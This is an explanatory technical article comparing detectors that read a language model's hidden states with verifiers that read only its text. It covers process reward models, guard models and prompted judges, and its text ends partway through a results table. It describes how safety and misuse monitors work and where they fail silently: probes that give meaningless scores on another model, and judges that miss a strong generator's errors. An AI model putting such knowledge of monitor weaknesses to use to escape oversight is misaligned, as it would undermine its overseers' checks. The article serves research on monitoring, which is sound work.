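# Detectors that read a language model's internal states and verifiers that read only its output: portability, cost and sharing

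## What each kind of detector reads

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Its answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong, so developers who rely on these models often add a second program that scores the output. The score might estimate whether a step in a calculation is correct, whether a statement is true, or whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The model being checked is called the generator. An internal detector reads numbers that the generator computes as it writes, while an output-only verifier reads only the prompt and the finished text.

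### One wrong answer on its way through a generator

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, print a problem about a party. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for six people. Three of them drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4, and one drinks 5. How many sodas remain? Condensed to four steps, the solution printed beside it runs:

1. Tina has 3 × 12 = 36 sodas.
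2. Five of the guests drink 3 × 3 = 9 and 2 × 4 = 8.
3. With the sixth guest's 5, the total is 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25.
4. That leaves 36 − 25 = 11.

The third step contains a stray 3. The total should be 22, and 14 sodas remain. A person wrote this solution, but suppose a generator had written the same four lines.

The generator first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the two generators that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers work on it one after another. Every layer does two things. Its attention heads look back over the text so far. Each head gives every token up to the current one an attention weight, with the weights summing to 1, and mixes information from those tokens in those proportions.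 At the plus sign after the 8, for instance, a head might put most of its weight on the 9 and the 8. Then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at that one position without looking at the others. The layer adds both results to the vector it received:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state of one token after layer ℓ. Each layer reads this state and only adds to it, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in these terms. The stream is a natural place to attach a detector because, in most current models, the components have no other channel for passing information between layers and positions.

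After the last layer, the generator multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For example, after "5 + 9 + 8" the equals sign might get 0.55 and another plus sign 0.40 (the numbers are invented). The generator then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws the plus sign, it appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next token. Anyone who reads only the answer sees the plus sign and can't tell that the equals sign, which was correct, had a probability of 0.55.

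*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks these signals by how much information they carry. The separate outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward networks determine the hidden state, the hidden state determines the token probabilities, and the probabilities determine how likely each possible meaning of the answer is. Each stage loses some information. The hidden state keeps the sum of the updates but not the individual updates, and a normalising step before the vocabulary scores discards the vector's length. Earlier stages therefore carry more information, though a detector can't necessarily make good use of it.

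Using token probabilities in place of a detector, and treating an improbable sentence as doubtful, works poorly. Azaria and Mitchell explain that a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with length, and rare words lower it further. Ten tokens at 0.8 each give 0.11, while four tokens at 0.6 each give 0.13, so the longer sentence is less probable even though the generator gave each of its tokens a higher probability.

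### The two detectors, by their inputs

An internal detector computes a score f(h), where h stands for whichever of the generator's signals it receives: hidden states, attention weights, token probabilities or some mixture. The plainest version is a linear probe,

f(h) = σ(w · h + b)

which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and an offset b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ. With a toy hidden state of three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), weights (1, 0.5, 1) and an offset of −1, the total is 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. A real probe on one of Azaria and Mitchell's generators would have 4,096 weights instead of three.

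A step or a prompt has many tokens, so the detector also needs a rule for combining them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) starts from the simplest rule, which averages w · h over all tokens. If one token in a thousand scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01, so some of the paper's probes take a maximum instead. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe of about 350,000 parameters that keeps a small running memory and produces a new score after every token.

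An output-only verifier computes g(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the generator's output. Because it must interpret the problem and judge the answer from the text alone, g is usually a language model itself. Some verifiers are general models with written instructions to grade the answer. Others are specially trained, such as process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution, and guard models, which label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.

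Both kinds of detector can produce scores that look identical. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a small internal detector for reasoning steps, illustrates both kinds with the same made-up scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for three steps. Either kind might give these scores on Tina's sodas, and a cut-off at 0.5 would then catch the third step.

Some borderline methods feed the finished text to a separate open model and attach a probe to that model's hidden states. By the definitions above, these are output-only verifiers, because they use nothing computed inside the original generator. In *Mycelium*, a survey of hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) call the separate model an inspector and ask researchers to report its use explicitly.

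Training an internal detector normally changes only the detector's weights and leaves the generator's frozen, so the generator gives the same answers it would have given without the detector. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, for example, takes 4,096 inputs and has layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It has about 1.1 million trainable parameters, compared with roughly 6.7 billion frozen ones in the smaller of their two generators.

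The text verifier in this form dates from 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to output the probability that a candidate solution is correct and used it to choose among 100 candidates per problem. Azaria and Mitchell published their classifier on hidden states in 2023. On topics absent from its training data, it separated true from false statements with an average accuracy of 71 to 83 percent, depending on the generator.

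### Who can run which

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sets out the terms auditors use for levels of access to an AI system. With black-box access, a user can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to an output) or sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access, including to the weights. Each level includes the ones before it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that anyone with the weights can compute the token probabilities, so access to the weights is strictly stronger than access to the probabilities.

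An output-only verifier needs only a prompt and a saved answer. This is less than black-box access, because the generator can be offline, secret or retired. An internal detector needs at least grey-box access. In practice, only people who run a model with openly published weights and providers who run a closed model on their own servers have this access. Google DeepMind could put probes on Gemini, as Kramár and colleagues report, but a customer who reaches Gemini through a text interface could not. Some interfaces return token probabilities along with the text, which exposes only the outermost of the internal signals.

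Anyone with the generator's weights can compute its hidden states after the text has been written. A hidden state depends only on the weights and the tokens so far, so running a saved text through the generator again reproduces the same hidden states, up to rounding. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI prepared their training data this way, running recorded conversations, including some produced by other models, through the company's own model, Beam.

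### What the scores are for, and how researchers grade them

One use of a detector is best-of-N, in which the generator writes N answers to the same question and the system returns the one the detector scores highest. If the detector scores individual steps, those scores have to be combined into one score for the answer. A common rule takes the lowest, because a single bad step can make a solution wrong. In an example from Ni and colleagues, three answers have step scores of (0.9, 0.3, 0.4), (0.5, 0.8, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.2). The lowest scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the system returns the second answer, even though the first contains the highest-scoring step. A larger N makes it more likely that the generator writes a right answer, but also that the detector gives a wrong one a high score. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to 400 answers per problem and then declined.

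Researchers grade a detector by comparing its scores with known labels. For example, a detector might give a suspicion score to each of ten solution steps, two wrong and eight right, where a higher score means the step is more likely wrong. The wrong steps score 0.9 and 0.4. Two of the right steps score 0.6 and 0.5, and the other six score below 0.4.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step scores above a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The two wrong steps and eight right ones make 16 pairs. The wrong step with a score of 0.9 is above all eight right steps, and the one with 0.4 is above six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

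PR-AUC is calculated from precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong steps that the detector flags. In the list, ranked from most to least suspicious, the first wrong step is in first place, where precision is 1/1, and the second is in fourth place, where precision is 2/4. A standard way of computing PR-AUC averages these two values and gives 0.75. Guessing would score about 0.2 here, the share of wrong steps in the set.

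AUROC and PR-AUC diverge when errors are rare. If we replace each right step with ten copies of itself, there are 80 right steps and still two wrong ones. The AUROC stays at 0.875, but the PR-AUC drops to about 0.55 because the second wrong step is now in 22nd place, behind twenty false alarms. A PR-AUC therefore means little without the score that random guessing gets on the same data. In Ni and colleagues' tests with the generator Qwen3-8B, random guessing gets a PR-AUC of 0.061 on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that includes Tina's sodas, and 0.524 on a trip-planning task. A detector with a PR-AUC of 0.52 would be far better than chance on GSM8K but no better than chance on trip planning.

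A company that runs a detector on live traffic usually cares about one cut-off, because every false alarm interrupts a legitimate user. It therefore fixes the false-alarm rate and measures recall at that rate. Suppose the ten-step detector is allowed one false alarm among the eight right steps, a rate of 12.5 percent. The cut-off must then lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and the detector catches one of the two wrong steps. If two false alarms are allowed, the cut-off can fall to just below 0.4, and the detector catches both.

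Alfano and colleagues tested monitors for cyber misuse, setting each to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations and then counting how many harmful passages it caught in the test data. Their probe caught 93.1 percent, while a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a large language model, caught 72.7 percent. But the probe was trained on over a million labelled passages, so some of the gap may come from its training rather than from what it reads.

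### The trade

Ni and colleagues note in the limitations section of *ReProbe* that their probes need training on the internal states of the generator they supervise and cannot be applied directly to another one, whereas PRMs can. English or algebra means the same whichever model wrote it, but the 700th number in one model's hidden state has no fixed relation to the 700th number in another's. The probes take far less compute to run, however, because the generator has already computed the hidden states they read. A probe adds only its own small calculation, while a text verifier must process the whole answer again with a large model.

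People choosing between detectors take one of three positions. Some would use a single output-only verifier for every generator, even though this means running a large model at each check. Others would train a small internal detector for each generator they use and retrain it when that generator changes. A third group hopes to train an internal detector once and use it on other generators, with some correction for the differences between their hidden states.

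## Why an internal detector fails on another model

All three camps accept that direct transfer does not work. Direct transfer means applying a detector trained on one generator to another, with no change to either. Sometimes the detector can't run because the new generator's signals are the wrong size. In other cases it runs, but its scores are unrelated to the answer.

### Signals of different sizes

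A linear probe with 4,096 weights can't score a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, and open models often differ in hidden-state size. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) covers six open models. Among them, Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, Gemma-4-12B has 48 layers and 3,840 numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers.

The problem grows when a detector reads several layers, because the size of its input then also depends on the number of layers. One version of Ni and colleagues' probe reads the hidden states of every layer. For each token, that would be 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers on Llama 3.1 8B but 36 × 2,560 = 92,160 on Qwen3-4B. Another version reads the attention weights that every layer gives to the five preceding tokens. With 32 heads in each layer, a 32-layer model has 32 × 32 × 5 = 5,120 of these weights per token and a 36-layer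 model has 5,760. The detector's first part is a matrix with a fixed number of inputs, so it can accept only one of these sizes.

Some generators don't have ordinary attention weights in every layer. Qwen3.5-9B, another of the models in Alpman and Altun's study, combines attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of computing a weight for each earlier token. A detector that needs attention weights from every layer would get none from the Gated DeltaNet layers.

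Token scores are the exception, because the ten highest scores for the next token are ten numbers in any generator, whatever its width or depth. But they carry less information than hidden states.

### Layers that don't correspond

Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B both have hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so a probe on a single layer of one will run on the other. But it is unclear which layer to attach it to, because the same layer number falls at different relative depths in the two models. Layer 21 is 58 percent of the way through Qwen3-4B's 36 layers but halfway through Gemma-4-E4B's 42.

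Depth matters because every layer adds to the residual stream. At early layers, the stream may not yet contain the information a probe needs, and later layers may change how the stream represents it. Even within one model, a modest change of layer can reduce accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Alpman and Altun's simplest native probes (probes trained and used on the same model) had a median AUROC of 0.87 at 60 percent depth and 0.81 at 50 percent.

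The usual remedy is to match layers by relative depth. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) numbers the layers from zero and divides each layer's number by that of the last one. Layer 25 of a 32-layer model is then at 25/31, or about 0.81, and its nearest counterpart in a 36-layer model is layer 28, at 28/35. However, nothing in training forces two models to reach the same stage of processing at the same relative depth.

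In one of Bakker and Louizos's safety tests, how well detectors worked on another model depended heavily on the choice of layer. They corrected for differences in coordinates between the models, which isolated the effect of that choice. On a percentage scale, the mean AUROC was 89.5 when they read both models at 0.85 of their depth, 77.5 at 0.80 and 74.6 at 0.90. They picked out the peak after seeing the test results, so it is probably partly due to luck, but a user who had settled on 0.80 in advance would have scored 12 points lower.

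### The same information in different coordinates

Even if two models have the same width and depth and their layers correspond, a probe trained on one will usually fail on the other, because the architecture lets a model store the same information in many different coordinate systems.

An orthogonal matrix R rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. One can replace every hidden state h in a trained model with Rh and adjust the weights so that the outputs stay exactly the same. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* for models with the kind of normalisation that is now common.

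Before each attention or feed-forward step, the model normalises the hidden state by dividing it by its length, up to a constant, and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. These per-coordinate gains would interfere with a rotation, but a matrix multiplication always follows them, so we can multiply them into that matrix. The remaining function, N, only divides by length. Since R doesn't change lengths, N(Rh) = R N(h).

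We can then follow the rotated state through the network:

1. Multiply every vector in the table that turns tokens into vectors by R. The residual stream now starts as Rh instead of h.
2. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with W Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is the transpose of R and undoes it. The layer computes W Rᵀ N(Rh) = W Rᵀ R N(h) = W N(h), which is what it computed before.
3. Replace every matrix V that writes to the stream with R V. An update u then arrives as Ru, and the stream becomes Rh + Ru = R(h + u), the old state after a rotation.
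4. Treat the matrix that produces the vocabulary scores like the other reading matrices. Its scores, and so all token probabilities, are unchanged.

The layers also contain steps that are not matrix multiplications, such as the softmax in attention. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that R does not affect these steps, because it cancels before the signal reaches them and is applied again only on the way out. *ARO* (2026) specifies that the same R must be used in the token table, all the layers and the vocabulary matrix. An older form of normalisation, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. Ashkboos and colleagues handle this by first moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

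Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a model with 200 million parameters. Its test loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, in one case with a different rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't need any particular coordinates.

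*QuaRot* (2024) rotates a trained model's hidden states to remove extreme values before compressing the model to 4-bit numbers. Before compression, the rotated copy gives the same answers as the original, but a probe trained on the original's hidden states would not work on the rotated copy.

The probe fails because it now computes w · Rh instead of w · h. The correct weights for the rotated model are Rw, since (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h. The rotation R destroys no information, but someone who has only w can't work out Rw.

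In a toy case with two coordinates, a wrong reasoning step gives model A the hidden state (2, 1) and a right step gives (−2, 1). The probe w = (1, 0) separates the two by reading the first coordinate. Model B holds the same information, but its hidden states are rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so each (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| | Wrong step | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state in model A | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
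| Score from w = (1, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| Hidden state in model B | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Score from the old w = (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Score from the rotated probe (0, 1) | 2 | −2 |

The old probe gives both of model B's steps the same score because it reads a coordinate that no longer distinguishes them. A turn of 180 degrees would have been worse because it would have reversed the scores, giving the wrong step −2 and the right step 2.

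With thousands of coordinates, a random rotation almost always turns w by nearly 90 degrees. The cosine between w and Rw measures their overlap, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, in size, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The old probe's overlap with the direction it needs is therefore typically under 2 percent.

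### Whether training picks the coordinates

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss that depends only on the probabilities the model gives to tokens. A model and all its rotated versions produce the same probabilities and therefore have the same loss, so reducing the loss doesn't lead separate training runs to the same coordinates.

The optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates, complicates this. Adam, a popular optimiser, scales each weight's update using a running average of that weight's squared gradients, so the path training takes depends on the choice of axes. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by rotations inside their attention heads. The two copies remained equivalent under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first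 step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 percent.

Trained models show signs of preferred axes. In the 200-million-parameter model that Elhage and colleagues studied, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, with unusually large values. If the coordinates were arbitrary, such values would be spread across all of them. Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalisation and rounding errors as the cause and provisionally attributed the large values to the Adam optimizer. A later LessWrong post by Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. Caples and Neuhaus trained a small language model with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, and the unusually large values did not appear.

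Even if two models trained with Adam end up with the same preferred axes, a detector may not transfer directly between them, because Adam does not determine which axis carries which information. Singh points out that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, because squaring removes the signs and works the same way in any order. The 90-degree turn in the toy example is such a change, since it swaps the two coordinates and flips one sign. Each training run starts from random weights, so two runs can put the same information on different axes.

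Separately trained models also differ by more than a rotation, since they learn from different data and don't acquire identical knowledge. Still, a rotation seems to capture much of the difference. Alpman and Altun fitted a rotation to unlabelled sentences and restored most of a probe's accuracy on questions about the prompt.

### A test on two models of the same shape

Bakker and Louizos measured direct transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These are the only two of their six main models with the same width (4,096) and depth (32 layers), so a probe trained on one runs on the other without modification.

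Bakker and Louizos used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the science set SciQ and the general-knowledge part of the exam set MMLU, each in a two-option and a four-option version. For every question, they took the layer 25 hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. They trained some probes to predict which option the model would choose and others to predict which option was correct. Each probe was trained on one model's hidden states for 60 percent of a dataset, then frozen and scored on held-out questions using the other model's hidden states.

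The mean AUROC was 48.0 across the 24 combinations of six datasets, two kinds of probe and two directions, each averaged over three random seeds. Guessing gives 50. Native probes averaged 96.6 across all six models.

Individual results varied widely around that mean. The highest was 69.5, for Llama probes predicting Mistral's choices on the two-option version of SciQ. The lowest was 19.6, also from Llama to Mistral on SciQ, for probes predicting the correct option, so their predictions were largely backwards. We should expect such a spread if a probe's direction overlaps slightly, by chance, with a useful one. The overlap biases all the scores in a dataset the same way, either toward the right predictions or away from them, so the AUROC can be well above or below 50. Flipping the scores would turn 19.6 into 80.4, but a user without labels for the new model wouldn't know to do that.

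Results on safety were similar. The two models answered prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, two sets that include harmful requests, and the probes predicted whether a guard model would label each answer unsafe. Direct transfer averaged 49.7. In a further test, the generator judged whether a saved answer was safe, and direct transfer reached 63.9. Most of the increase came from probes that predicted the generator's own verdict, which averaged about 73, against 54 for probes that predicted the correct verdict. Standard errors were as high as 14 points, so the result may reflect a real partial overlap between the two models or just chance.

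The two models do hold usable information in a compatible form. When Bakker and Louizos described each hidden state by its distances to a shared set of texts, transfer on the trivia questions rose from 48.0 to 94.0. Their method also pools all the layers, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fixing mismatched coordinates and how much from fixing mismatched layers.

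These figures all come from one pair of models, and a new random seed changes the data split and the probe but not the models. The main reason to expect the same failure in other pairs is the rotation argument, which applies to any two models with this architecture.

### An error message or a plausible number

The software stops with an error if the sizes don't match, because it can't multiply 4,096 weights by 2,560 numbers. A mismatch of layers or coordinates produces no error, because the detector can still compute a weighted sum of any 4,096 numbers, and σ turns that sum into a score as usual. Cutting or padding the hidden state until it fits removes the error, but the detector still fails, now without warning.

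In the toy example, the old probe gives both of model B's steps a score of −1, which σ converts to 0.27. This is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the detector passes both steps, and an operator who looks only at the scores might conclude that model B makes no mistakes.

The detector can also be wrong while giving a probability near 0 or 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old probe gives a weight of 0.5 to one of the new model's extreme coordinates, which has a value near 20 at every token. That coordinate alone adds about 10 to the total. Since σ(10) is above 0.9999, the detector would flag every step with near certainty unless other coordinates offset it. Catching such failures reliably requires comparing the scores with labelled examples from the new generator, but direct transfer is meant to avoid the need for those labels.

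### Why text avoids the problem

An output-only verifier also has hidden states in arbitrary coordinates, but its final scoring layer was trained on those coordinates. The verifier receives the generator's answer as text, splits it into tokens with its own vocabulary, looks up its own vector for each token and computes its hidden states from those vectors. It can still score the answer if the generator treats "25" as one token and it splits "25" into "2" and "5", because it never receives the generator's tokens.

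Language models share a format for text but not for hidden states. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right tokens, and those tokens stand for the same characters whichever model writes them. The loss therefore constrains the network's inputs and outputs but not the coordinates of the hidden states between them.

Bakker and Louizos's safety experiments used a single guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to label the answers of six main generators, whose hidden states ranged in size from 2,048 to 4,096 numbers, and later those of three more. The guard received each prompt and answer in the guard's own chat format and needed no adjustment for any of the nine generators. Because its labels served as the ground truth, the experiments did not measure its accuracy on each generator.

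Ni and colleagues measured the accuracy of eight ready-made process reward models (PRMs) on reasoning steps written by Qwen3-8B. PRMs need the end of each step marked, so they prompted the model to put every step on its own line. Over eight sets of problems, the best PRM averaged a PR-AUC of 0.565 at finding wrong steps, compared with 0.278 for guessing. It did not use Qwen3-8B's hidden states.

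## The case for one output-only verifier for every model

Because every language model outputs text, a single verifier can check all of them. A company could run it on a closed model's answers and keep using it after switching to another model, without collecting new labels or retraining. If the verifier's weights are public, an outsider such as a regulator can recompute every score from saved conversations, without the generator's weights.

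In their survey, Belikova and Rykov sort hallucination detectors, which look for false or unsupported statements, by the access they need, the signal they read, the unit of text they score and whether they can work through a separate model. They mark the last criterion "not applicable" for detectors that read only text. They name portability as the main advantage of these text-only detectors and note that detectors of internal signals often depend on one architecture, layer or checkpoint (an exact saved version of a model's weights). Giving up internal signals doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors and found that more access to the model raised the best scores but did not guarantee robust gains.

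However, Belikova and Rykov warn that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on data like its training data but less portable to other models and domains. This also applies to specially trained text verifiers, which learn from very large labelled sets, so a verifier that accepts any model's text can still score some models' text inaccurately.

### How a process reward model scores a solution

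Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did best among the eight PRMs that Ni and colleagues tested. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, built their PRMs from language models already tuned for maths. They replaced the layer that scores the vocabulary with two small layers that output a single number. On Tina's sodas, such a PRM would work like this:

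1. Software splits the solution into steps at the blank lines, which gives four.
2. The PRM cuts the problem and solution into its own tokens and runs them through all its layers in one forward pass.
3. At the last token of each step, the new layers turn the PRM's hidden state into a score. Attention only looks back, so the score for step 2 can't depend on step 3, and one pass yields all four scores.
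4. A fixed rule combines the four scores into one.

Suppose a solution's four steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives about 0.02. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest, 0.1. Either rule would reject this solution, but they can disagree about others. Ten steps at 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while three steps at 0.75 each have a product of 0.42, so multiplication ranks the shorter solution higher and the minimum ranks the longer one higher.

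Under both rules, one bad step can make a solution fail verification. But *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that generators occasionally make a mistake partway through and still reach the right answer.

For Math-Shepherd's PRM, Wang and colleagues instead kept the vocabulary layer and trained the model to predict one of two special tokens after each step, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential". This let them use ordinary language-model training without changing the architecture.

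### Where the step labels come from

A PRM needs a label for every step in its training solutions. Human annotators labelled the steps in PRM800K, a public set of maths solutions, but human labelling is expensive. Wang and colleagues automated it by having a second model write eight continuations from each step. They labelled a step as good if at least one continuation reached the known answer. This gave them labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and about 270,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set.

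These labels can be wrong. Suppose the completer makes eight attempts from Tina's third step, which has a total of 25. If it corrects the stray 3 in one attempt and reaches 14, the faulty step will count as good. A softer label records the share of attempts that succeed, here 1/8.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters on ProcessBench, where a PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. They scored each PRM by F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones. A PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with completer-based labels averaged 40.1. The average was 46.5 when a 72-billion-parameter language model labelled the same solutions, and 56.5 with human labels on only 264,000 solutions. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the completer and the language model agreed on where the error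 was, about 40 percent of the data. The resulting PRM roughly matched the one trained on all the language model's labels.

The six large PRMs in Ni and colleagues' comparison, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, used between 253,000 and 860,000 labelled solutions. Collecting that much labelled data is easier to justify if the verifier will be used with many generators.

### Guard models and prompted judges

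A guard model usually gives its verdict as a word. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, which has versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects. It was trained on over 1.19 million samples. Qwen3Guard remains a standard baseline, and *UniGuard* (2026) tests a newer guard of 0.6 billion parameters against it.

Qwen3Guard receives instructions, a list of harm categories and the conversation, and writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". To get a score from a guard with two labels, developers usually take the probabilities of the two label tokens and rescale them to sum to 1:

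score = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))

If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether there is a risk. This guard adds up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes" before computing the score. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which operators can choose to treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

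The score can be high for poor reasons. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports tests of Llama Guard, an early guard model, on replies consisting of a single space. The average probability of "safe" was 62.1 percent when the user's prompt was harmless and 29.0 percent when it was harmful. Since the reply was blank in both cases, the guard was partly scoring the prompt.

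A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions. It reasons in text about the answer and ends with a verdict such as "Correct" or "Incorrect". It generates this reasoning token by token, whereas a PRM scores a solution in a single pass. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which fails when they can't solve it. On hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1 percent of the cases where it rejected a right answer.

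An auditor can read a judge's reasoning, which is an advantage over a bare score, but that reasoning can be flawed even when the verdict is correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested judges that pick the better of two answers and reports a rate of right choices with flawed critiques of about 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Prompted judges do better than trained process reward models (PRMs) on unfamiliar tasks. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests verifiers on the steps of agents that use software tools. Many PRMs trained for maths or web navigation struggled to exceed 55 percent accuracy, and general models offered through commercial APIs did best. Even if one verifier can serve every generator, different tasks may therefore still need different verifiers, unless the verifier is a large general model.

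### One verifier, several generators

Some verifiers work well across models. Wang and colleagues used the same process reward model (PRM) to choose among 256 answers per problem from each of three generators. On 500 problems from MATH, choosing with the PRM instead of by majority vote raised accuracy from 39.4 to 44.5 percent for LLaMA2-70B, from 44.2 to 46.0 for LLemma-34B and from 45.4 to 47.0 for DeepSeek-67B. The solutions in the PRM's training set came from much smaller models. But Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned all three generators on the same maths dataset, so the generators' solutions probably looked alike.

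*HumblePRM* (2026) reports a harder test, in which verifiers supplied the reward for training a generator to handle safety questions about images. The verifiers, built on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, were used unchanged with a generator from another family, Gemma 4 E4B. Training on step scores raised the generator's result on ambiguous images from 59.0 to 63.6 percent, but training with a verifier that scored whole answers lowered it to 55.4 percent.

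Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models each answer problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge the answers of all 15. Most judges accepted the large majority of right answers from any generator, but they rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. These rates come from problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the difference isn't due to the stronger model making its mistakes on harder problems.

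The kinds of errors generators make partly explain this. Weak generators contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. Strong ones tend to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the wrong solution reads like a right one.

This weakens the argument from auditing. Suppose two generators each get 20 answers in 100 wrong, and an auditor counts the errors that Qwen2.5-72B flags. Ignoring false alarms, the verifier would flag about 14 errors for one generator and 3 for the other at the rates above. The auditor would conclude that one model makes four times as many errors as the other, when the two are equally accurate.

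Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges that filter out wrong answers. With strong generators, the two judges gave similar results, and filtering raised the share of right answers by at most about 10 percentage points. Both judges and generators have improved since then.

The behavior of guard models also varies with the generator, and less predictably. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) tested guards on replies from eight models to 6,795 harmful queries. It counted how often a guard changed its verdict on the same reply when retrieved documents accompanied the query. Replies from gemma-7b-it caused the fewest changes for Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most for GPT-oss-20B, a general model used as a guard. A generator whose replies get consistent verdicts from one guard may therefore get inconsistent verdicts from another.

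### A PRM on reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, including false starts and repeated checks. Qwen3-8B, for example, finds the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to − 100 by pairing the numbers, which gives −50. It then rechecks its method on series of four, two and six terms before giving the answer. Mathstral-7B, a standard maths model, gets −50 in a few lines.

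In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM could guide both kinds of model. At each step, the generator wrote five possible continuations, the PRM scored them, and the highest-scoring one became part of the solution. The table gives accuracy in percent for a single unguided attempt and for an attempt guided by the PRM.

| Generator | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
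|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard models* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
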